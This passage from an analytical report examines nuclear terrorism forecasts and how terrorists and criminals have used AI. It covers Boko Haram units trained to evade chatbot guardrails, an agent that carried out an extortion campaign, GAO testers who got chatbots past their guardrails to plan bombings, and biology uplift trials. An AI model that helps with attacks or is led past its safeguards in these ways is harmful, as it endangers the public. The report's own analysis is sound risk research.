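| Probably not connected with either | 3,147 | 68 percent |

Only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which thieves often take for their scrap value. These sources could contaminate an area but cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. IAEA (2025) judged that three of the 2024 incidents were probably related to trafficking or malicious use.

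Weapon-usable material is rarer still. IAEA (2024) counted 13 trafficking cases with highly enriched uranium and three with plutonium between 1993 and 2023, excluding small plutonium sources such as those in smoke detectors. Most cases involved only grams. The last seizures of a kilogram or more were in 1994, when police in St Petersburg and Prague each recovered just under 3 kg of highly enriched uranium, each about a tenth of a significant quantity.

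Sellers could ask far more for nuclear material than it was worth, as a case in Italy shows. Two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the 1970s, and one is still missing. In 1998 members of several Italian crime families tried to sell the other to undercover police posing as Middle Eastern buyers, who had bargained them down to $12.6 million. The rod held about 280 grams of uranium, a fifth of it uranium-235, so collecting 25 kg of uranium-235 would have taken nearly 450 such rods.

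The database includes only what governments detect and choose to report, so the IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. Police uncover many attempted sales by posing as buyers, and in some cases the seller appeared to be offering a sample from a larger stock. These stings also make it harder for terrorists to buy material, because neither buyers nor sellers can tell whether they are dealing with the police.

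### Forecasts made after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September, many specialists thought a nuclear attack by terrorists was fairly likely. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not if governments did not change course.

The following year, Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 arms specialists, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). It covered nuclear attacks by states as well as terrorists, but about four-fifths of the specialists thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. CBS News reported that, on average, they put the chance of an attack at 16.4 percent within five years and 29.2 percent within ten. The median for five years was only 10 percent, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of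 nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), so a minority with very high estimates had raised the average.

The physicist Richard Garwin gave a much higher estimate of 20 percent a year, which comes to 89 percent over a decade. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called a figure ten times lower more plausible because fissile material is so hard to get.

All these numbers are judgements, and the reasoning behind them is hard to see. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, tried to make that reasoning explicit in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He starts with two groups that are both willing and capable. He gives each a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can take one of four routes.

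| Route to a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five gets what it needs. The group then has a 40 percent chance of turning this into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. An attempt therefore ends in a nuclear explosion with probability

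0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 percent. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29 percent. Bunn notes that the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in the fifteen years before 2006, which works out to a 10 to 20 percent chance per year that each of two groups makes an attempt. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15 percent lowers the risk of an attack over a decade to 16 percent. Keeping 30 percent but halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making it into a bomb lowers the risk to 8 percent. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion and calculates that even a 1 percent risk over a decade would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. The case for guarding the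 material better therefore doesn't depend on the higher estimates.

### Why the sceptics gave much lower odds

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, called the chance of terrorists getting a bomb "vanishingly small". In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he listed about twenty hurdles that a group would have to clear, such as finding a corrupt insider who is not an informer, moving the material unnoticed, and assembling a skilled and loyal team. If the group has an even chance of clearing each hurdle, its chance of clearing all twenty is 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

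This argument is weaker than it looks. Splitting one difficult step into four smaller ones does not make it harder, so each smaller step should have a higher chance of success. Bunn's 5.6 percent, spread evenly over twenty hurdles, would mean an 87 percent chance at each, while one in a million would mean a 50 percent chance. There is very little evidence on which is closer. The hurdles are also linked, so a group with a well-placed insider might clear several at once. A group that fails can also try again.

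Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) argues that terrorists need everything to go right, so several mediocre defences can add up to a good one. Levi criticises officials for dismissing any defence that an ideally competent enemy could get past. Real groups make mistakes, and one that hates to fail may abandon a plan with only moderate odds of success. The histories of Aum and al-Qaeda support him on this point, because both groups wasted time on hopeless schemes and moved on to attacks more likely to work.

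### Updating on two quiet decades

No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. If the risk was 29 percent a decade, the chance of two decades without an attack was 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50. If it was 1 percent, the chance was 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98. Someone who thought both estimates equally likely in 2006 should now give the higher one a weight of

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.98) = 0.34

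and the lower one 0.66. The quiet period is evidence for the sceptics, but only enough to move an even bet to about two to one. The same calculation works for the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Risk per decade | Chance of two quiet decades | Weight left after an even start against 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 89 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Allison | 50 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent |
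| Lugar's average, Bunn's example | 29 percent | 50 percent | 34 percent |
| Bunn's model with the lower chances of success | 8 percent | 85 percent | 46 percent |

Garwin's estimate has held up very poorly, and Allison's now looks doubtful even though it covered only the United States. The record so far does not rule out the more moderate estimates. It would take about ninety years without an attack to put the odds at twenty to one against the 29 percent estimate. Distinguishing an estimate of 1 percent from Mueller's one in a million would take far longer, because an attack is very unlikely under either.

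The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same, which it almost certainly did not. Governments moved or destroyed much of the most poorly guarded material, and the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapon-usable material fell from more than fifty in the early 1990s to 22 by 2020. Al-Qaeda lost its sanctuary and then, in 2011, its leader. The forecasters wanted this kind of response, so a warning that was right in 2005 could have helped prevent an attack. If the risk was 29 percent in the first decade and 8 percent in the second, the chance of two decades without an attack was 65 percent, and the even bet shifts only to about 40 against 60.

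The risk could also rise again. In *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, argued that the threat was growing, while the terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins took the opposing view.

Failed attempts offer a little more evidence than the absence of explosions. In Bunn's model, four in five attempts to get nuclear material fail. The chance that all known attempts would fail is therefore 51 percent if there were three and 26 percent if there were six. The record is consistent with both Bunn's figures and much lower ones.

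### Which obstacles depend on nuclear material

Both groups failed first at getting fissile material, an obstacle specific to nuclear weapons. An open-weight model is free to download, and the person who downloads it can find out within minutes whether it works. Al-Qaeda had no such way to check uranium from a stranger in Khartoum. In Bunn's model, the risk of a nuclear attack would rise from 29 to 86 percent a decade if every attempt to get the material succeeded and nothing else changed. However, someone who uses AI to help make a physical weapon still needs the ingredients, and having them is not always enough, since Aum's biologists failed with bacteria they already had.

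An AI model might help with some of these organisational obstacles more than others. Both groups lacked the right specialists, and a model that answers technical questions might partly make up for that. It would be less help with Asahara's habit of basing deadlines on prophecy, or with al-Qaeda's scattered projects. The effect on secrecy is harder to judge, but large teams are difficult to hide, so if a model let five people do the work of fifty, the police would have fewer chances to catch them.

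Motive depends least on the technology. Very few groups have wanted to kill on this scale, and a better tool does not by itself make anyone want to. But Bunn points out that motive and difficulty are connected, because groups are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. Asahara wanted a nuclear war but settled for sarin. The number of groups that have tried to get a bomb is therefore a poor guide to how many would try something easier.

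## AI in the hands of terrorists and criminals

Al-Qaeda spent eight years looking for nuclear material and experts who could turn it into a bomb. Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria, needed only laptops, chatbot accounts and a few visiting instructors to start using AI. By December 2026, terrorists and criminals had used AI models in insurgent warfare, lone attacks and extortion. Nobody has yet documented a model helping a non-state actor kill people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

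### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said both main factions had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The factions asked for help repairing weapons, designing explosive devices, planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong.

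Both factions set up specialist units that queried the models, managed paid accounts and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign operatives visited one faction between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. The trainers also taught ways around guardrails. When an account became unusable, the units moved to another.

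Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and improve their tactics. One recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said AI had helped the group learn that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. In The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, a former commander describes using AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches, but 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

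Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI made any attack possible. The insurgency had killed tens of thousands of people before ChatGPT appeared, and would have continued without it. Foreign trainers who came to teach AI may also have taught other skills, so former members can't easily tell which improvements came from AI. AI most likely gave commanders quick answers to questions they would otherwise have settled by asking experienced fighters or by trial and error.

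According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, so the study does not cover the newest models or their guardrails.

### Plots by individuals

Lone attackers have used chatbots too. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, kept a database of that year's cases. Plotters asked models about explosives and how to avoid detection, made pictures of their intended attacks, and refined their plans in conversation with the models.

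In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the attacker had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A knife attack takes no technical knowledge, so ChatGPT probably affected the manifesto more than the attack.

The November 2025 bombing in Delhi is a more serious case. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators allege that the principal accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. But it was a car bomb that killed more than a dozen people, and police had seized almost three tonnes of explosive material from the same network shortly before. The network had supplies, members and other sources of instruction, and would probably have attacked without a chatbot.

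In other cases the model may have mattered more as a companion than as a source of information. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get this kind of support from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who coached them over social media. Some attackers now turn to chatbots.

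Nobody knows whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Emily Klein, who studies online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but that it can speed up someone's radicalization by confirming their grievances. Earlier virtual planners could do the same, but each could coach only a limited number of people at once.

### Extortion by one person

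The strongest evidence that AI makes malicious users more capable comes from ordinary crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched for vulnerable networks, collected passwords and helped choose which files to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay, and drafted the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000.

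Extortion gangs did all of this before AI, but Anthropic judged that a campaign on this scale would have taken a team without it. The same report describes someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write or repair essential parts of the program without Claude, so the model may have made it possible for this person to supply other criminals.

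Both judgements come from Anthropic, whose model, Claude, the criminals misused. The company could see what they asked Claude to do, but not whether they could have hired a programmer or switched to another model. Switching has become easier since then, because a leading open-weight model now attempts complete attacks on simulated networks and refuses no requests.

AI helped the extortionist more than it helped the bombers because the extortion took place entirely on computers. An AI agent can break into a network, copy the files and write the demand. A bombing can require things an agent cannot do, such as buying chemicals, driving a car to the target or keeping a frightened accomplice from going to the police.

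### How many cases there are

By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, knew of over 30 publicly reported cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which someone had used AI for practical help. This total, from its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), is the most widely quoted. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

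It has explained little about how it finds and selects cases. It counts only public ones, so it depends heavily on arrests and prosecutions, which often become known months or years after the conduct. It misses plots that police never discovered and those in which investigators did not check the suspect's chatbot history or kept it secret. The total almost certainly understates how often violent people use AI.

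The death count may overstate the harm AI has caused, because it can include deaths in cases where the attacker used a chatbot but it made no difference. The mass violence category also includes attackers with no political aim. The average of just over two deaths per case is what one would expect from knives, guns and small bombs.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, gives a narrower count. It identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It leaves out places such as Nigeria and India, as well as propaganda, which many more extremists make with AI. The two counts are therefore compatible, and both are small enough that a few new court cases would change them noticeably.

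### What chatbots will answer

Tech Against Terrorism also tested how readily 27 models help with questions based on real terrorist activity, grading nearly 2,500 responses. It asked each question in up to three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as a researcher. To judge uplift, it compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

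About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a search would easily find. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of the time, they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research and kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

Some of that rise is hard to avoid. Researchers, journalists and police officers ask about terrorism too, and a model that refused them all would be less useful. But most chatbots can't check who is asking and must rely on what users say about why they want the information. Anthropic now offers graded access to security professionals, which is one answer to this problem, though it works only for models that stay on a company's own servers.

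People can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, and the two copies in the sample altered this way complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Among models with their guardrails in place, being open or closed did not determine how they ranked on safety. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

The test's results are too low for several reasons. Each conversation consisted of one question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. The questions covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Even a mildly persistent user would succeed more often.

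Other features push the average up or make it hard to interpret. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and the average counts a little-used model as much as ChatGPT. Without the two altered copies, the share of helpful responses would have been as low as just over a quarter. Each model gave only about 92 responses on average, so chance could move its score by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. The order of models ranked next to each other therefore means very little, but the jump from 17 to 42 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

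DW and ICCT both reported the finding as a third of models, but it was a third of responses. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported newer research in which three in five models failed the organisation's safety test. That figure counts models, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier share of responses.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, got similar help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the covert tests, which took place in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots helped plan bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each time, the guardrails refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

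Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were feasible. The information in them was not new, but GAO thinks that putting it together without the chatbots would have taken weeks or months. Faster planning helps an attacker most if planning takes up most of the time. The Delhi network's stock of explosives suggests that getting supplies can take much more work than planning.

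### Trials of biological uplift

Asking a model questions shows what it will provide, but not how much the answers help someone. To measure that, researchers give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare their results. Three such trials in biology from 2025 and 2026 stand out.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and switched off the guardrails for those using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

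The third trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers led by the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to the two groups. In summer 2025 the participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the judges did not know who had used a model.

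| Trial | What participants did | Result with a model | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote a plan | Average score of 63 percent | Average score of 25 percent |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Solved problems at a computer | About 4.2 times as accurate | Baseline |
| Active Site | Worked in a laboratory | 5.2 percent completed the workflow | 6.6 percent completed the workflow |

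The models helped greatly with written tasks but made no measurable difference to how many people completed the laboratory workflow. A beginner can read a correct instruction and still contaminate a sample. The result fits the experience of Aum Shinrikyo's biologists.

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks, because very few people finished, four with a model and five without. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four.

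People with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without a model. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A model could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

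Small gains at each step could add up. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has an even chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If a model makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, more than five times as high. The trial showed no such increase in completed workflows, but so few participants finished that it could easily have missed a smaller increase.

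All three trials used models from 2025, and the participants' skill also limited the results. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so someone who learned to ask better questions might gain more from the same model.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey as a sign that the biological danger is greater than earlier studies found. The RAND paper was not a controlled trial, so it is better evidence of what models can explain than of what a beginner can do with the explanation. A larger laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to settle the disagreement, but it would be expensive, and its organisers would have to avoid teaching anyone something dangerous.

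### How quickly terrorists take up new technology

The sceptics start with the history of terrorism. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations for which a failed experiment can be fatal. A failure can waste scarce money, expose members to the police and embarrass the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and effective.

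When terrorists do innovate, they usually adapt something already on sale. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking ran out. CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment and support work, and to help the police as well as terrorists.

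In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion from the Islamic State's record. Its supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, mostly to make images and news bulletins. After a 2024 bulletin used an artificial newsreader, they argued over whether their religion allowed such tools. In June 2025 the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared in its magazine that AI was a personal duty for every Muslim, but soon retracted the statement as a mistake. The magazine's advice was shallow and included asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest fashion.

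The same group had been much more inventive with weapons. It modified commercial drones to drop explosives and improved its vehicle bombs through repeated trials. The quality of those bombs fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, largely because so many skilled engineers had been killed. A chatbot might partly make up for such a loss, but it can replace only the part of an engineer's knowledge that people can put into words.

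Juelich's interviews weaken one part of the sceptics' case. Boko Haram had trainers, specialist units and paid accounts while the Islamic State's magazine was recommending fashion businesses, so what a group publishes for its supporters may be a poor guide to what its commanders do. The interviews do much less to weaken the claim that the effects are modest, since everything the former members described was a somewhat better version of what Boko Haram already did.

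The preference for cheap and familiar tools that sceptics attribute to terrorists is also a reason to expect them to use AI widely, even if most of that use is unspectacular. A chatbot is already on sale, costs little and needs no special training for simple uses. If they use an open-weight model, no company can see their questions.

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their colleagues at Harvard assume that a major attack has happened and examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Pazzanese's (2026) account in the Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*,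 stresses a warning that companies must act now.

Publishing predictions that could turn out wrong is an improvement on much of the writing about terrorism and AI. But these predictions are about how an attack would happen, not how likely one is, so years without an attack will test them much less than they tested the nuclear forecasts of the 2000s. The paper making these predictions also shares an author, Juelich, with the Boko Haram study, so the two are not fully independent.

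The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. CSIS mainly describes the typical group, while the pre-mortem is about a single exceptional event. Broekaert and Clarke accept both points. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likely ones only moderately worse. The two sides disagree mainly over how much the habits of typical groups reveal about the exceptional one. Those habits would have been a poor guide to Aum Shinrikyo and its sarin attack.

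An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI developers should give conventional attacks about as much priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism specialists to do so. The documented cases support this, since nearly all the violent ones involve ordinary weapons. But a developer with limited staff may be right to put biological attacks first, because one successful attack could kill more people than all the recorded cases combined.

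### Why wide access has not yet led to a catastrophe

Aum and al-Qaeda never got past the first step towards a nuclear bomb, but the first step in misusing AI is easy. Teenagers, insurgents and extortionists have all taken it, and guardrails have slowed them but not reliably stopped them. There has been no catastrophe so far, so either obstacles later in the process must have prevented one, or too few people want to cause one.

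The laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill still hinders attackers. They also need to obtain materials and hold a group together under pressure. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and an AI model can do little to keep an attacker from panicking. Each of these obstacles is easier to overcome than the shortage of fissile material, but an attacker has to overcome several of them.

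The absence of a catastrophic attack is also much weaker evidence of low risk for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the period is so short. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the models of that year could give far less help than today's. If models have been good enough to help much with an attack for only one year, then even with a 50 percent annual risk of a catastrophic attack, there would be an even chance of having seen none. So many people also have access to AI that, by the earlier arithmetic for many holders, a tiny chance that any one of them would carry out such an attack could add up to a considerable risk.

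Hacking has the fewest remaining obstacles, since it needs no laboratory or explosives, and one criminal with an AI agent has already done the work of a hacking team. So far the known victims have lost data and money. A similar attack on a hospital's systems or a power grid could kill people, even if the attacker did not intend to.

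## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the limits of deterrence

Governments can't take an AI model back from everyone who has downloaded it, but they can threaten to punish people who misuse it. Punishment deters an actor when

*q* × *C* > *G*

Here *q* is the actor's estimate of the chance that the victim will identify and punish it, *C* is the loss the actor would suffer from the punishment, and *G* is what the actor expects to gain from the attack. The table applies the condition to three invented actors who all expect the same gain.

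| Actor | Expected gain | Cost of punishment | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government that would lose its cities and its power | 10 | 1,000 | More than 1 percent |
| A group that would lose its sanctuary | 10 | 20 | More than 50 percent |
| A scattered group whose members are ready to die | 10 | 5 | More than 200 percent, which is impossible |

Al-Qaeda in 2001 most resembled the group with a sanctuary. It attacked the United States even though it had camps in Afghanistan to lose, and it lost them within months. The scattered group values the attack more than it fears even certain punishment, so better detective work would not deter it. A government can still threaten someone the group depends on, or make the attack less likely to succeed.

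### Whether a state could secretly arm terrorists

A terrorist group cannot make fissile material, so it depends on a state that has some. One of American leaders' main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003 was the fear that a hostile state might secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested whether such a state could expect to stay anonymous. They reasoned that a government that didn't mind retaliation could attack directly, so arming terrorists makes sense only for a government that expects to escape blame.

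Because there is no data on nuclear terrorism, Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, used the Global Terrorism Database to count how often conventional attacks were traced to the group responsible. The data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
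|---|---|
| All attacks | 40 to 45 percent |
| Up to 4 deaths | 40 percent |
| More than 100 deaths | 73 percent |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97 percent |

The last figure comes from only 37 attacks, of which investigators traced 36. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 86 percent. Even then, anyone planning a far deadlier attack would have a poor chance of escaping detection. Terrorists also often claim their attacks, which makes attribution easier than it would be if they stayed silent. Press answered this kind of doubt in a discussion below *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013), a summary of the study. He pointed out that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

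After tracing an attack to a terrorist group, the victim must also find the state behind it. The database gives no success rate for this step, so Lieber and Press rely on the small number of suspects. Few states sponsor terrorists, and most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. A government handing over a nuclear weapon would also want a competent group that it had trusted for years, and investigators would connect such a group with that government. In 2013 they thought Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

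The list of suspects has since grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran's uninspected uranium would be enough for several bombs after further enrichment. But investigators would still start with only a few governments. If they have a 73 percent chance of identifying the group and then a 50 percent chance of finding its sponsor, the sponsor's chance of exposure is 0.73 × 0.5, or about 37 percent. That is far above the 1 percent that deters the government in the first table.

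Lieber and Press conclude that giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would be as suicidal for a government as launching the weapon itself. This matters because terrorists may be willing to die, but deterrence can still work on the governments they need as suppliers.

### Nuclear forensics

Investigators could also use nuclear forensics, the study of seized nuclear material or explosion debris, to find out where the material came from and who handled it. Different reactors produce plutonium with different proportions of isotopes, for example. One of those isotopes decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when someone last purified the plutonium. Investigators then compare these findings with samples and records from known plants.

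The method works well only if that collection is fairly complete, and it has gaps. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found that American capabilities had improved since 2010 but still lacked resources in most areas. Several agencies shared the work, but none was in charge of all of it. A five-year plan due in October 2019 had not appeared by April 2021. The committee also stressed that forensics might be needed to stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country.

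Lieber and Press think this debate puts too much weight on laboratory forensics. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits past attributions to phone intercepts, informers, ordinary police work and tips from allies. They also want American officials to stop complaining in public about weak forensics. In the deterrence condition, *q* is the attacker's own estimate, so a government that talks down its abilities makes an anonymous attack look more feasible. This advice is awkward for the National Academies, since reporting shortcomings publicly is one way to get them fixed.

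### Suppliers who did not mean to supply

The argument covers only a government's deliberate decision. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, objects that the material might instead come from an individual such as Abdul Qadeer Khan. A reader of Lieber and Press's summary raised the possibility that a government could arm terrorists and then blame a rogue officer. Press replied that Iran's supreme leader would hang an adviser who proposed this plan and assured him that the Americans and Israelis would be merciful once they heard the bombs were stolen.

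Theft is a bigger problem. In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the study's statistics but considers a deliberate handover far-fetched to begin with. It thinks terrorists are more likely to steal highly enriched uranium, of which the world had about 1.39 million kg. A significant quantity is 25 kg, less than one part in 50,000 of that stock.

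A government could try to deter carelessness too. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* notes that terrorists could get a bomb only through a state's act or negligence, and in 2008 Graham Allison asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. They might, but a threat to retaliate is hard to believe. An American president is unlikely to destroy Russian cities because a guard sold some uranium. The threat could also do harm, because a government that expects punishment for losing material has a reason to hide the loss when other countries most need to know about it.

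### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that recommends tracking AI chips, also describes a form of deterrence between great powers. If only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, it might invent weapons that disabled every other country's, including their nuclear forces. The three expect rivals to sabotage that country's AI project before this happens, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

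The sabotage could become more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's power or cooling.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can already threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, because frontier AI depends on huge, visible buildings and companies with weak security. It proposes making this threat more predictable. Governments would tell one another what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree on ways to check that a project is harmless.

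Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but it works quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the attempt succeeds |
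| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that cannot survive one |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress these differences. They write that sabotage does not depend on retaliation or attribution. A government that fears losing its data centre has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who attacked it.

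By the definitions used for nuclear weapons, then, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. It threatens to make the project fail, with little further punishment. This creates a difficulty that critics noticed early. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *G* the gain from winning the race and *K* the money and effort that sabotage would waste. Racing stops being worthwhile only when

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *K*)

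If a country would gain 100 from a successful AI project and lose 10 in wasted effort from a sabotaged one, sabotage must succeed more than 91 percent of the time to deter it. If failure instead meant a loss of 1,000, as nuclear retaliation might, a failure rate of about 9 percent would be enough. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the same point: a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

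Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose slower and safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all inspection and kept going, everyone else would know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, which is much less than the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests.

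### Why terrorists fall outside it

Threatening to sabotage data centres does not deter a terrorist group that has none. Someone who wants to misuse AI can download a finished model, and sabotaging its developer after that achieves nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this, and relies on deterrence to restrain what great powers want to do and on nonproliferation, including controls on chips and weights, to limit what terrorists can do. The nonproliferation measures draw on the controls on fissile material rather than on Cold War deterrence.

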